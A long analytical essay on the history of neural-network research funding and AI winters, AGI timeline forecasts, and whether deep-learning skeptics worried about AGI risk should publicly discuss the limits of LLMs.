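The big money went to symbolic AI. Olazaran cites an estimate that ARPA provided about 75 percent of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974, most of it for symbolic work at a few universities. The next generation of students heard little about neural networks. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, quotes a leading 1983 textbook that dismissed them in two sentences, on the ground that none of the attempts to start from a random network had "met with any degree of success".

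Peter Hart's career illustrates how researchers followed the funding. Hart worked on SRI's robot, and when ARPA stopped paying for it, he moved to expert systems, programs that apply hundreds of rules taken from interviews with specialists. In 1983 he co-founded a company to build them. The best-known expert system, XCON, turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing plans for the company DEC. It started with 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

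A few people kept working on neural networks through the 1970s, among them Stephen Grossberg and James Anderson in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Geoffrey Hinton in Britain. Olazaran describes them as isolated individuals who mostly retreated into neuroscience and psychology, with a larger share in Europe than before. The retreat into those fields helped the work survive, because a model of memory or vision could interest people who had no hopes for thinking machines. Their projects were also small enough to continue without ARPA's money.

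### Two winters for the rest of AI

Symbolic AI had crises of its own. *AI winter*, an archived Wikipedia article, dates the two main ones to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. The usual explanation for the first is a 1973 report to a British research council by the mathematician James Lighthill, who opposed funding for a general science of machine intelligence. The report mainly threatened one laboratory, in Edinburgh. Lighthill approved of computer models of the brain, as long as researchers kept them close to psychology and neurobiology, so he was more favorable to network research than to attempts to build general AI.

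Haigh argues in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the cuts mostly hurt a few elite laboratories, whose members later wrote the history. SIGART, the main American society for AI researchers, grew from 1,241 members when the report came out to 3,500 in mid-1978. Joining a society is cheap, so these figures are weak evidence about grants or jobs, but they make it very unlikely that people were leaving AI in large numbers.

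The second winter was much worse. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts found they needed new experts to maintain the rules. DEC alone had 59 technical staff doing this by 1989. Military funding shrank too, and at the end of 1987 DARPA (formerly ARPA) gave up its main project to build a self-driving vehicle. Haigh thinks this slump lasted two decades. By 2010, books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as they had at the peak.

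Even so, most established academics seem to have stayed. In a later column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports no evidence that AI professors moved to other areas of computer science in large numbers. But grants became harder to get, which left fewer places for doctoral students and junior researchers. Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999. The field probably lost more potential recruits than existing researchers. Others continued their work under new names. Rule-based programs became "business logic", and neural networks came under "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott had predicted this in 1984, when he imagined a collapse in which "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else".

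### The return of neural networks

The revival of neural networks started shortly before the expert systems business collapsed. In 1986 Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation could train networks with several layers, which Minsky and Papert had guessed would lead nowhere. Paul Werbos had described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but few people had noticed.

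NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, was an early success. It reached 95 percent accuracy on the text it was trained on and 78 percent on a new passage. A rule-based program called DECtalk still did better, but network enthusiasts pointed out that DECtalk had taken about fifteen years to develop and NETtalk a summer. DECtalk's creator replied that the part of DECtalk comparable to NETtalk had taken only three years.

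By one count that Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers grew from about 200 in 1986 to 1,200 in 1988. A meeting in 1985 drew 60 people, and the largest one in 1988 drew 2,200. At a 1986 conference, nobody recognised Widrow until a speaker mentioned his work from 1963 and he raised his hand. DARPA also resumed funding, but at a lower level than its advisers wanted. They proposed $390 million over eight years, about $49 million a year, and DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year.

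The consensus against neural networks changed largely because outsiders arrived who had never shared it. Few of the new researchers seem to have been converts from symbolic AI. In a 1990 survey of 700 neural network researchers, three quarters had entered the field since 1984. Only 18 percent came from computer science, compared with 34 percent from electrical engineering and 19 percent from the physical sciences. Minsky was still criticising the method in 1988.

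Enthusiasm for neural networks faded again in the 1990s, when many machine learning researchers came to prefer other methods, above all support vector machines. These find the boundary that separates two kinds of example by the widest margin. Training a support vector machine always reaches the best solution to the problem as posed, while training a network with backpropagation can get stuck at a poor one. Support vector machines also often did as well as networks or better on the small datasets then available, so the preference was reasonable. Banks used a network by Yann LeCun to read cheques, but this didn't persuade most researchers that larger networks were worth the trouble.

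In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a small programme on neural networks under Hinton, who had moved to Toronto. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio joined it. Two years later Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks one layer at a time, which revived some interest. The network that eventually won over the field didn't use this technique, so the programme's main contribution was probably to keep a community of researchers together and give their students a reason to stay in the field.

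Two of those students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the 2012 ImageNet contest with Hinton. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the correct category wasn't among the program's first five guesses. Their network was wrong 15.3 percent of the time, against 26.2 percent for the best entry from another team. The 2011 winner's error rate had been 25.8 percent, so the rival methods had stopped improving. The network had about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in under a week, on two graphics cards made for video games. Within a few years most computer vision researchers had switched to deep learning.

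### How much time was lost

The pseudonymous essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, argues that computing power was the limit all along and that neural networks could not have won in the 1970s. When computers are weak, researchers can always get better results by building their own knowledge into a program, so the most general method looks like the worst. It then gets little funding, which keeps it looking bad, a cycle gwern calls an "epistemic trap". In this account, the field escapes only when hardware gets so cheap that people can try the method with almost no money.

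A rough calculation supports a good part of this. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski, one of NETtalk's two creators, observed that the cost of computing had been falling about tenfold every five years. The two graphics cards used in 2012 cost around $1,000 together. At Sejnowski's rate, equal computing power in an earlier year y would have cost

$1,000 × 10^((2012 − y)/5)

That comes to $100,000 in 2002, $10 million in 1992 and $100 billion in 1972. The early figures are probably too low, since real supercomputers of the time cost more. The training data would also have been missing, because the ImageNet photographs came from the web and researchers released the collection only in 2009. Nobody could have produced the 2012 result in the 1970s, whatever Minsky and Papert had written. Marshall Yovits, who managed Rosenblatt's navy funding, similarly thought that a large perceptron would have been "pointless"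 in the 1960s even if there had been money for it.

The 1990s also support this. By the end of the 1980s, neural networks had government programmes, journals and well over a thousand researchers, but their big success still took more than twenty years.

There is also evidence that progress was delayed. *The Perceptron Controversy* argues that the famous networks of the late 1980s and early 1990s had only tens of thousands of weights, and that 1960s hardware could have trained networks of that size if anybody had known about backpropagation. SRI's second Minos machine, from 1962, already stored its weights in magnetic cores. A machine of this kind with 10,000 weights, each updated 10,000 times a second, could have made 100 million adjustments a second. A computer engineer replied that such hardware would have been far too expensive, because a network has to use every weight for every answer,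 while an ordinary program reuses the same small processor. The exchange did not settle the matter, but if the original argument is right, something like the 1986 revival could have happened ten or even twenty years earlier.

An earlier revival seems less likely to have brought 2012 much closer, given the price of computing. The second decline, though less famous, may well have caused a longer delay than the first because it happened when the hardware was nearly ready. By 2002 a well-funded laboratory could have afforded the machine. It would have needed many attempts, and a hundred week-long runs would have taken one machine about two years, but a company or government that believed in the method could have managed that. gwern partly concedes this, granting that people with the right techniques could have produced impressive results on supercomputers years earlier. If finding those techniques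 took a lot of trial and error, more researchers would have found them sooner. A delay of five to ten years seems a fair guess, and most of it would date from after 1995.

### What is different now

According to Haigh, early AI depended on government because it was concentrated in a few laboratories, needed expensive computers and had nothing to sell. Today's leading developers are also few and need far more expensive computers, but they have paying customers. In the 1960s, anyone who doubted that perceptrons would lead to intelligence had little reason to think they were useful. Now investors could decide that deep learning will never produce AGI and keep funding it because it writes software.

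Researchers who kept working on deep learning after the field turned against it would also face different conditions today. Kohonen or Grossberg could continue with a salary and a modest computer, but nobody could train a leading model that way now. Today's researchers would, however, have models that anyone can download and textbooks that explain how to train deep networks. Minsky and Papert could dismiss networks with many layers on a hunch because no impressive ones existed at the time.

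Supporters of neglected methods can fairly cite this history too. LeCun spent years in an unpopular minority, and his doubts about LLMs have put him in another. If gwern's trap is real, some method may look hopeless today only because nobody has tried it at scale, but a method that really is hopeless would look the same. People remember the perceptron because neural networks eventually succeeded. Expert systems also lost their backers in the late 1980s, and nearly forty years of cheaper computing have not made them a serious route to AGI.

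## How a consensus against deep learning would change the arrival date of AGI

When researchers lost interest in neural networks in the 1990s, they probably delayed deep learning by some years. A consensus against deep learning today could similarly delay AGI, if deep learning leads there. If it doesn't, the consensus might bring AGI closer, because people would stop working on the wrong approach. The consensus might also change the arrival date very little.

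### Sooner, because LLMs absorb the talent

François Chollet made the best-known claim of this kind on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024, when he said that OpenAI had single-handedly set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He said OpenAI had caused the leading companies to stop publishing their best research, which everyone had shared openly four years earlier. It had also set off the excitement about LLMs, which drew in people and money that could have gone to other ideas. He called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the path to AGI. He also said that in 2015 or 2016 about a thousand times fewer people worked on AI, yet they made faster progress because they explored more directions.

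A consensus against deep learning would end the excitement but not the secrecy, because a company that found a promising replacement would have good reason to keep it to itself. Mike Knoop, who runs the ARC competition with Chollet, worried more about the secrecy. He said that open sharing had produced the transformer, and that the companies were now betting that one of them would make the next breakthrough alone.

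Chollet's thousandfold figure also weakens his argument. If only 5 percent of today's researchers worked on alternatives to LLMs, they would still outnumber the whole field of 2015 by fifty to one, so a shortage of people can't be the problem. He could reply that the variety of their ideas matters, rather than the number of people. But many of the directions researchers explored in 2015 were kinds of deep learning, and that work led to the transformer. His memory of those years therefore supports variety within deep learning more than it supports leaving it.

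Later events also count against the claim. Chollet said in the same conversation that existing technology had reached a plateau, and Knoop expected the ARC puzzles to take years to solve. Six months later, o3, an LLM from the company Chollet blamed, solved about three quarters of them.

Yann LeCun called the field a "monoculture" in June and said that building better language models might be a path to human-level AI, but "kind of a slow way", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). His company had raised $1.03 billion in March, the largest first funding round of any European startup, so rival ideas get some money.

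The blogger Bill Benzon gave a better reason to think that companies will stay with LLMs too long. In *Is AI about to enter a period of stagnation* (New Savanna, 2024), he worried that they would fall for the sunk cost fallacy and keep spending on LLMs. Nobody can promise results from basic research by a certain date, so a company that has to earn back the price of its data centres will prefer something it can ship. If Benzon is right, a strong consensus against deep learning could help by giving managers an excuse to stop.

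### Later, because the money would leave

Investors who gave up on LLMs could put their money into property or oil instead of funding LeCun or Chollet. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AI companies' revenue has levelled off far below what could justify their spending, which raises fears of a crash and big cuts in AI development. Such a crash would also hurt the alternatives to LLMs. Nvidia, for example, has invested in LeCun's company and earns much of its money by selling chips to LLM developers.

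Airspeed records show how progress can stall when nobody has enough reason to replace a technology that has reached its limits. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander describes how the record rose through three or four generations of engine, each replacing one that had reached its limits. Ramjets reached theirs at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had enough economic or political reason to develop anything better, so the record still stands. The comparison isn't exact, because many more people would pay for a more capable AI than for a faster aeroplane. But investors who had already paid for AGI and not received it would be slow to fund another attempt.

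When the perceptron lost its backers, the money stayed in AI because symbolic AI was ready to take it. No rival to deep learning is in that position now, so this history is less reassuring than it looks.

### Little change, because the companies would switch

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander disagrees with both accounts. He argues that the leading companies have no reason to risk an unproven method while LLMs keep improving with scale. If scaling stopped working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume from where it had stopped.

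Continual learning may be one of the ideas that companies have put off. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that a model that learns on the job makes little commercial sense while companies train a new one every couple of months, because each customer would need a separate copy and would have to teach it again after every upgrade. The reader expected the big companies to find the idea much more attractive if their present approach began to falter.

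There is some evidence that good ideas go unused. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reports a claim by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that somebody could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention made it easier to spread training over many chips. If Douglas is right, the field still took two years to pick up an idea that was within reach, at a time that Chollet remembers as unusually open, so an estimate of a few months seems optimistic.

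Alexander's account also depends on who loses faith first. If a company's engineers see scaling fail, they will look for another approach while the company still has money. If investors lose faith first, the money may run out while the engineers still think LLMs are working.

### How long a successor might take

The right idea may not have been proposed yet. Alexander estimated the wait in that case with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted T years will probably last about T more. The transformer is nine years old, so a discovery of the same size should be about nine years away. Alexander dates modern deep learning from 2010, sixteen years ago, so another discovery that big should be about sixteen years away.

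One can derive the odds by assuming that the present is an ordinary moment in the method's reign, as likely to fall early in it as late. Let W be the remaining wait. The fraction of the reign that has already passed is T/(T + W), and by the assumption it is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The successor comes within t years if that fraction is above T/(T + t), so

P(successor within t years) = 1 − T/(T + t) = t/(T + t)

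This equals one quarter when 4t = T + t, or t = T/3, so there is a 25 percent chance of a successor to the transformer within three years, and of a successor to deep learning within about five. Alexander notes that people who trust LLMs expect AGI to take about as long.

A different assumption gives a similar answer. Suppose that every year brings the same chance of the discovery, and that the odds reach 50 percent after T years. Then

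P(successor within t years) = 1 − 2^(−t/T)

and the 25 percent point comes at 0.415 × T, which is 3.7 years for the transformer and 6.6 for deep learning. The two formulas disagree much more about long waits.

| Years until the chance reaches | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Lindy's Law | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Transformer, constant yearly chance | 3.7 | 9 | 30 |
| Deep learning, Lindy's Law | 5.3 | 16 | 144 |
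| Deep learning, constant yearly chance | 6.6 | 16 | 53 |

The rule that gives a one in four chance that something replaces the transformer by 2029 also gives a one in ten chance that nothing replaces it before 2107.

The answer depends heavily on the starting year. Someone who thinks the field went wrong with the multi-layer perceptron, in 1967, must set T to 59 years, which moves the 25 percent point out to about twenty years. The rule also doesn't guarantee that the next big discovery will be the one AGI needs. If AGI takes two discoveries as big as the transformer, one after the other, and each has a constant yearly chance of being made, with a median wait of nine years, the 25 percent point is about 12.5 years away, compared with 3.7 years for a single discovery.

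The calculation also doesn't account for how many people are looking for the next breakthrough. In 1976, nine years after the multi-layer perceptron, Lindy's Law would have given even odds of a successor by 1985. Modern deep learning, the next step on Alexander's list, arrived in 2010. The rule allowed a 21 percent chance of a wait that long, so the delay doesn't refute it, but few people were working on neural networks for much of that time. Alexander expects growing numbers of researchers, and help from AI itself, to make the next discovery come faster than the rule predicts, so he treats the rule as an upper bound on the wait. That seems fair while the field is growing, but it would not be after a consensus that led most researchers to leave.

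### An example with invented numbers

The effect of such a loss depends on what the remaining researchers do. A simple model illustrates the trade-off, though every number in it is invented.

Suppose that the world puts 100 units of effort a year into AI, and that 5 percent of it goes to alternatives. Suppose too that deep learning is a dead end, and that at the present rate the right alternative is 20 years away. Doubling the effort rarely doubles the speed of discovery, because people duplicate each other's work, so let the speed grow with the square root of effort. Then

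wait = 20 years × √(5 / effort on alternatives)

Now a consensus forms against deep learning, and total effort falls by 70 percent, to 30 units. If 40 percent of what is left goes to alternatives, they get 12 units, more than before, and the wait falls to about 13 years. If they get only 10 percent of it, they have 3 units, and the wait rises to about 26 years. The break-even share is the one that leaves them with the same 5 units:

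30 × share = 5, so share = 17 percent

The break-even share is 17 percent under any rule by which more effort means faster discovery, not just the square root. But the size of the gain or loss depends on the rule. If speed grew in proportion to effort, the two waits would be about 8 and 33 years.

A deeper cut makes it much harder to come out ahead:

| Fall in total effort | Share that alternatives need to break even |
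|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 50% |
| 95% | 100% |

Alexander's prediction corresponds to the case in which companies don't cut their budgets. If they put all of that money into alternatives to deep learning, the 20-year search would shrink to about four and a half years. Alexander expects an even shorter search because proposals for alternatives already exist.

Which methods count as alternatives depends on how much of deep learning one rejects. LeCun would include his own world models, but someone who thinks deep learning has no part in AGI would put them with the wasted 95 percent. On that stricter view, alternatives may get only 1 percent of today's effort, and after a 70 percent cut in total effort they would need only about 3 percent of what remained to break even. A method this neglected has little to lose from the cut, but it also gains little if the people who leave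 LLMs move to other kinds of neural networks, as most of those who have left so far have done.

### If deep learning would have worked

The example took it for granted that the doubters are right. Let p be the chance that they are wrong and that deep learning would have led to AGI, and suppose that in this case the loss of faith delays AGI by five years. If they are right, and alternatives get the 40 percent share, it brings AGI forward by seven. On average, the consensus then brings AGI forward by

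7 × (1 − p) − 5 × p = 7 − 12p years

which is positive only when p is below 7/12, or about 58 percent. Someone who gives deep learning a 10 percent chance should expect the consensus to bring AGI about six years closer. Someone who gives it 80 percent should expect a delay of two and a half years.

These figures are sensitive to the assumptions. If the delay is ten years instead of five, the threshold falls to 41 percent. With only a 10 percent share for alternatives, the consensus delays AGI whether or not deep learning works. The delay is limited, though, because the better-funded alternative would produce AGI after 13 years anyway. If deep learning would have produced AGI in three years, abandoning it could delay AGI by at most ten.

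### What a cut would take away

The model's square root depends on which ingredient of research is scarcest, and this is disputed. If good ideas are scarcest, money matters less than the model implies. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find and that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Ramez Naam argues that further acceleration would need exponentially more money and computing power. But they are describing deep learning, which many thousands of people have been improving for years. A neglected method may still have easy discoveries left, in which case even a small group would progress quickly.

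Patel, like Anthropic, expects AI to do much of this research soon. He grants that AI's recent successes in mathematics include few new theories, but says this matters less in AI research, because companies need a training recipe to work and don't need a theory of why it does. If he is right, LLMs could do much of the search for alternatives, and halting their development would slow that search. Researchers could still use the models that anyone can already download.

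Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the importance of computing power. Patel (2026) interviewed them together in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it more likely than not that AI systems that do research will keep improving and soon make enormous progress, even with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives this a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Their answers bear on what would happen if researchers lost faith in deep learning, though neither was discussing that. If Kokotajlo is right, a halt in buying chips would do little to delay AGI so long as somebody kept the AI systems doing research on existing chips. If Erdil is right, the delay would be considerably longer.

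The best new evidence somewhat favours Kokotajlo. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Noahpinion, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it. But the report relies on Anthropic's private data, and Hanson notes that some people see the jump as a one-off or a result of how the company measures progress.

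### Computers waiting for an idea

Whether a shortage of computing power would hold back a new method also depends on how many chips are already in data centres. A compute overhang is a stock of hardware large enough for developers to scale up a newly found method at once. LLMs benefited from one. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT, mainly for video games, and could easily adapt them to AI. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had already moved to computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of 2022.

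Almost all of that capacity now has paying users, which is why the piece describes a crunch. A consensus against deep learning would turn the crunch back into an overhang, because the data centres would still exist and their owners would rent them out cheaply. This could improve the bad outcome in the invented example. If the people working on alternatives spent all their money on computing and its price halved, their 3 units would buy as much as 6 did before, and the wait would be about 18 years instead of 26.

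The overhang also shortens the time between a discovery and its full effect. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which companies have now done. If a new paradigm were found in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly train models the size of a human brain. It could even use old hardware if Steven Byrnes is right that a gaming chip is enough. AGI would then arrive abruptly, perhaps a year or two after a discovery that few people had noticed.

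This advantage would shrink over time. AI capacity has grown nearly fivefold a year since 2022, so about four fifths of it is less than a year old. If buying stopped, the stock would quickly be far smaller than it would otherwise have been. Chips also wear out, so if the discovery took 13 years, most of today's data centres would be scrap by then. Gamers would still pay for better graphics chips, as they did before ChatGPT, so developers could start from those, but they would have to rebuild the rest.

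### Where current forecasts stand

Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from next year to the second half of the century, partly because the definitions differ.

Among the earliest forecasts is *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the AI Futures Project, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that 2027 will bring AI so good at AI research that a company would rather keep it than the best human researchers. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at 50 percent. METR's report was the largest reason for the change. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, Zvi put the odds for 2027 at a little under 50 percent and warned against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

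Patel moved as far, having earlier in the year put superintelligence most of a decade away. Gary Marcus and the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute are at the cautious end. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) points out that Hassabis said AGI was "5 to 10 years" away in January but gave a date of about 2030 by June. Marcus sides with the January estimate.

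| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 | Patel |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 | Patel |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Patel |
| Hassabis, June | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2030, give or take a year | Marcus |
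| Marcus | The same | Not this decade | Marcus |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Patel |
| Expert panel | AI better than 90% of professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The panel's experts gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it comes before 2039 and a 25 percent chance after 2065. Including the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall median is somewhere in the later 2050s.

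The early forecasts are for a world in which researchers still believe in deep learning. Lifland and colleagues explicitly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If Patel is right about 2030, the right alternative would come nine years too late to help even in the favourable case of the invented example, where it arrives in 2039. The panel's dates leave plenty of time for a change of method to matter. The model's 20-year wait would end in 2046, which is close to the superforecasters' median of 2047 only by coincidence.

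Patel's view also shows that a forecaster can agree with much of what skeptics say and still expect AGI soon. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) said he had argued for a year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, and that people who think GPT-6 can automate all office work are "totally wrong". He expects AI researchers to supply the missing abilities. The field could therefore agree with LeCun about the limits of LLMs without changing Patel's date much, as long as it kept paying for LLMs.

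Recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow, which favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress most. AI experts had also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The panel's shorter-range forecasts look too slow as well. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 percent success, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. The panel's median of 2050 is therefore probably too late, although its experts could be wrong about software and still be right that lawyers and managers will take much longer to replace.

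## Whether those who doubt deep learning should say so

Persuading the field that deep learning is a dead end could speed up or delay AGI, so skeptics have to consider the effects of their arguments as well as whether the arguments are true. Deciding whether to voice their doubts is easier for skeptics who want AGI soon.

### Skeptics who want AGI

François Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024 to "redirect more AI research focus toward architectures that might lead toward" AGI, according to the competition's website, as quoted by Freethink. They also wanted to stop breakthroughs from becoming trade secrets, so they required anyone who wanted prize money to publish their code. At the launch, the best program solved 34 percent of the puzzles, while most people could solve 84 percent. The prize for reaching 85 percent was $500,000. Such a prize probably redirects more research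 than an essay does, because it pays researchers to work on a weakness and shows them when they have overcome it. Gary Marcus has instead relied on essays and on urging investors to back hybrid systems.

The main risk for Chollet and Marcus is that they are wrong. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a consensus against deep learning brings AGI closer on average only if deep learning had less than a 58 percent chance of reaching it. They limit this risk by keeping neural networks as one part of the system, so a field that took their advice would still be improving neural networks.

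With ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize published an exact description of something that models couldn't do. That is useful to Chollet, but it gives a skeptic who fears AGI reason to dislike the prize, because companies then built models that could do it. The best score rose from below 1 percent in March 2026 to almost 100 in September. Models were getting better at many things in those months, so it is unclear how much the test contributed.

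### The case for silence

In September 2025 Thane Ruthenis, who had forecast that spring that LLMs would not lead to AGI, asked how much those worried about AI should speculate in public about what LLMs lack. They have reason to discuss what LLMs can't do and how hard that would be to fix, because they need to judge how soon AI will be dangerous and which safety methods will work. But researchers trying to make AI more capable want to know the same things. If LLMs are a dead end and the companies refuse to accept it, anyone who convinces them brings AGI closer.

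A common excuse for publishing is that one's theories are probably wrong and that hardly anybody will read them. Ruthenis answers that this is no reason to publish, because the post then does no good either. Let q be the chance that a claim about LLMs' limits is true, r the chance that people act on it, B the good it does if both happen, and H the harm. Publishing is worthwhile if

q × r × B > q × r × H

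The probabilities cancel, leaving B > H, so an author who is unsure of a theory faces the same question as one who is sure of it.

The probabilities cancel only if the same readers do the good and the harm, however. Safety researchers and capability researchers read different things. If r_s and r_c are the chances that each group acts on the claim, publishing is worthwhile when

r_s × B > r_c × H

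A post that safety researchers are five times as likely as other readers to act on would be worth publishing even if the possible harm were four times the possible good. But an author can't control who reads it. Ruthenis once published an argument against LLMs, probably *A Bear Case*, partly on the assumption that barely anyone would see it. Readers voted it up to about 400 points, a lot for LessWrong, and Ruthenis reported "mixed feelings".

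The formula also leaves out the case where the skeptic is wrong but people believe them. If the field gave up on deep learning by mistake, a skeptic who fears AGI would welcome the delay. This gives such a skeptic a reason to speak, which gets stronger the less sure they are of being right.

Ruthenis also answered the claim that the companies have already thought of everything. A company has limited attention and, like any large organisation, its own fashions about which ideas are promising. One post won't change a researcher's mind, but many posts about the same gap might persuade a few researchers to work on it. Ruthenis gave "agency" and "continual learning" as possible examples of such gaps. Obscurity also protects ideas less than it used to, since a company could have a model search much of the internet for overlooked ones.

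Ruthenis also argues that people who think the companies are making a terrible mistake must believe they understand AI better in some respect, so they should expect some of their ideas about building it to be better too. This is less convincing. Most worries about AGI concern whether people could control it, and someone can be right about that without knowing what LLMs are missing.

For years, Steven Byrnes has said openly that LLMs won't reach AGI, but he often declines to argue for it, in case a good argument helps somebody find an approach that would. When he has a promising idea, he reasons that if it is true and necessary for AGI, someone else will eventually publish it, and he can discuss it freely then. In the meantime he works on safety problems that don't depend on it. A secret idea may also be essential to making AGI safe, in which case waiting wastes time that safety researchers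 badly need, but Byrnes thinks there is plenty of other useful work to do first. He decides case by case, calls the process "super annoying and stressful", and says he will never know whether he decided correctly. He evidently thought his March 2026 argument about continual learning was worth the risk of publishing.

### What silence costs

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), safety and governance expect LLMs to develop smoothly into superintelligence. If he is right that LLMs won't, most of these people are preparing for the wrong kind of AI, and methods that work on LLMs might fail on something quite different. If the few who expect a different kind of AI keep their reasons to themselves, the others can't weigh those reasons and will go on as before.

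Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, made a more general case for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), written at the request of the evaluation group that later became METR. He made what he called a wild guess that the benefits of sharing information about what LLMs can and can't do are five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress. He argued that companies that underestimate their own models take too few precautions, for instance against theft, and that governments mostly act when they see evidence of dangerous abilities. He also argued that the people pushing hardest for progress learn the least from this information, because they use the models every day.

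Christiano's history of chains of thought partly supports the view that the companies already know. Several people had the idea independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. But the idea spread slowly, which fits Ruthenis's point that an idea can be known and still neglected. Christiano attributes this to limited access to GPT-3 and to the technique not yet working very well. If he is right, talking about the idea more would not have helped it spread much faster.

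Christiano's estimate doesn't easily apply to skeptics who fear AGI. He thought recent progress had come mainly from scale, so knowing a model's weaknesses in detail made little difference to its developers. If deep learning is a dead end, scale is no longer the key, and a hint about the missing idea could help developers a great deal. His ratio is therefore more persuasive for publishing test results than for publishing a diagnosis with a suggested fix. In practice he and Ruthenis don't disagree much. Christiano wants evaluators to publish what they find, and Ruthenis would obviously not publish a detailed plan for AGI just to win an argument.

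Silence can also damage trust. If a safety researcher warned lawmakers about LLMs for years and then turned out to have privately thought them a dead end, lawmakers would reasonably discount the next warning, including one about whatever replaced LLMs. Even if nothing leaks, once outsiders know that people who fear AGI hide their doubts about LLMs, they can't take anything those people say about LLMs at face value. The secrecy also doesn't work very well, because a skeptic who refuses to explain for safety reasons reveals that the explanation might be useful.

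In a 2023 forum debate with Byrnes, another writer argued that people who worry about speeding up AI misjudge these choices because of a psychological bias. In this writer's view, they more readily believe in a long, uncertain chain of events by which their work might do harm than in an equally long chain by which it might help. Byrnes replied that some actions do bring AGI closer for almost no benefit, and that nobody can recognise them without weighing the benefits against the harms. The reply is fair, but the same bias could still distort that weighing.

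### Encouraging LLMs as a diversion

A LessWrong commenter who writes as Ebenezer Dukakis went further than advising silence, and suggested that people who think LLMs can't become AGI, but fear the kind of AI that could, should help companies sell LLMs instead of campaigning for a pause. The commenter compared this to promoting the QWERTY keyboard to make everyone type a little slower.

In a hypothetical economy with 26 tasks, labelled A to Z from easiest to hardest, LLMs can learn A to Q, but R to Z need a new and more dangerous kind of AI. Once LLMs do the first 17 tasks cheaply, an inventor of the new kind can earn much less from those and has to make most of the money from the last nine. Automating A to Q also takes time, which safety researchers can use. Dukakis therefore proposed in a comment that governments tax basic AI research heavily and treat work on applications more favorably,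 which would draw companies' staff away from dangerous new ideas. Dukakis argued that officials can't easily tell a good safety method from a bad one, but they can tell basic research from applications.

The writer whom Dukakis was answering agreed almost completely, and said that scaling was safe and that governments should encourage it and ban or discourage new theoretical research. The writer doubted only that the big companies would settle for scaling LLMs, because they are set on reaching AGI.

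Dukakis had already seen the plan's main weakness, which is that selling LLMs may create enough excitement to draw more people into basic research too. If a boom makes total spending on AI twenty times larger while the share going to alternatives falls from 50 percent to 5 percent, alternatives get twice as much money as before, even though they look more neglected. Something like this seems to have happened, since the LLM boom made investors willing to give billions to the researchers who, according to Transformer, are leaving the big AI companies.

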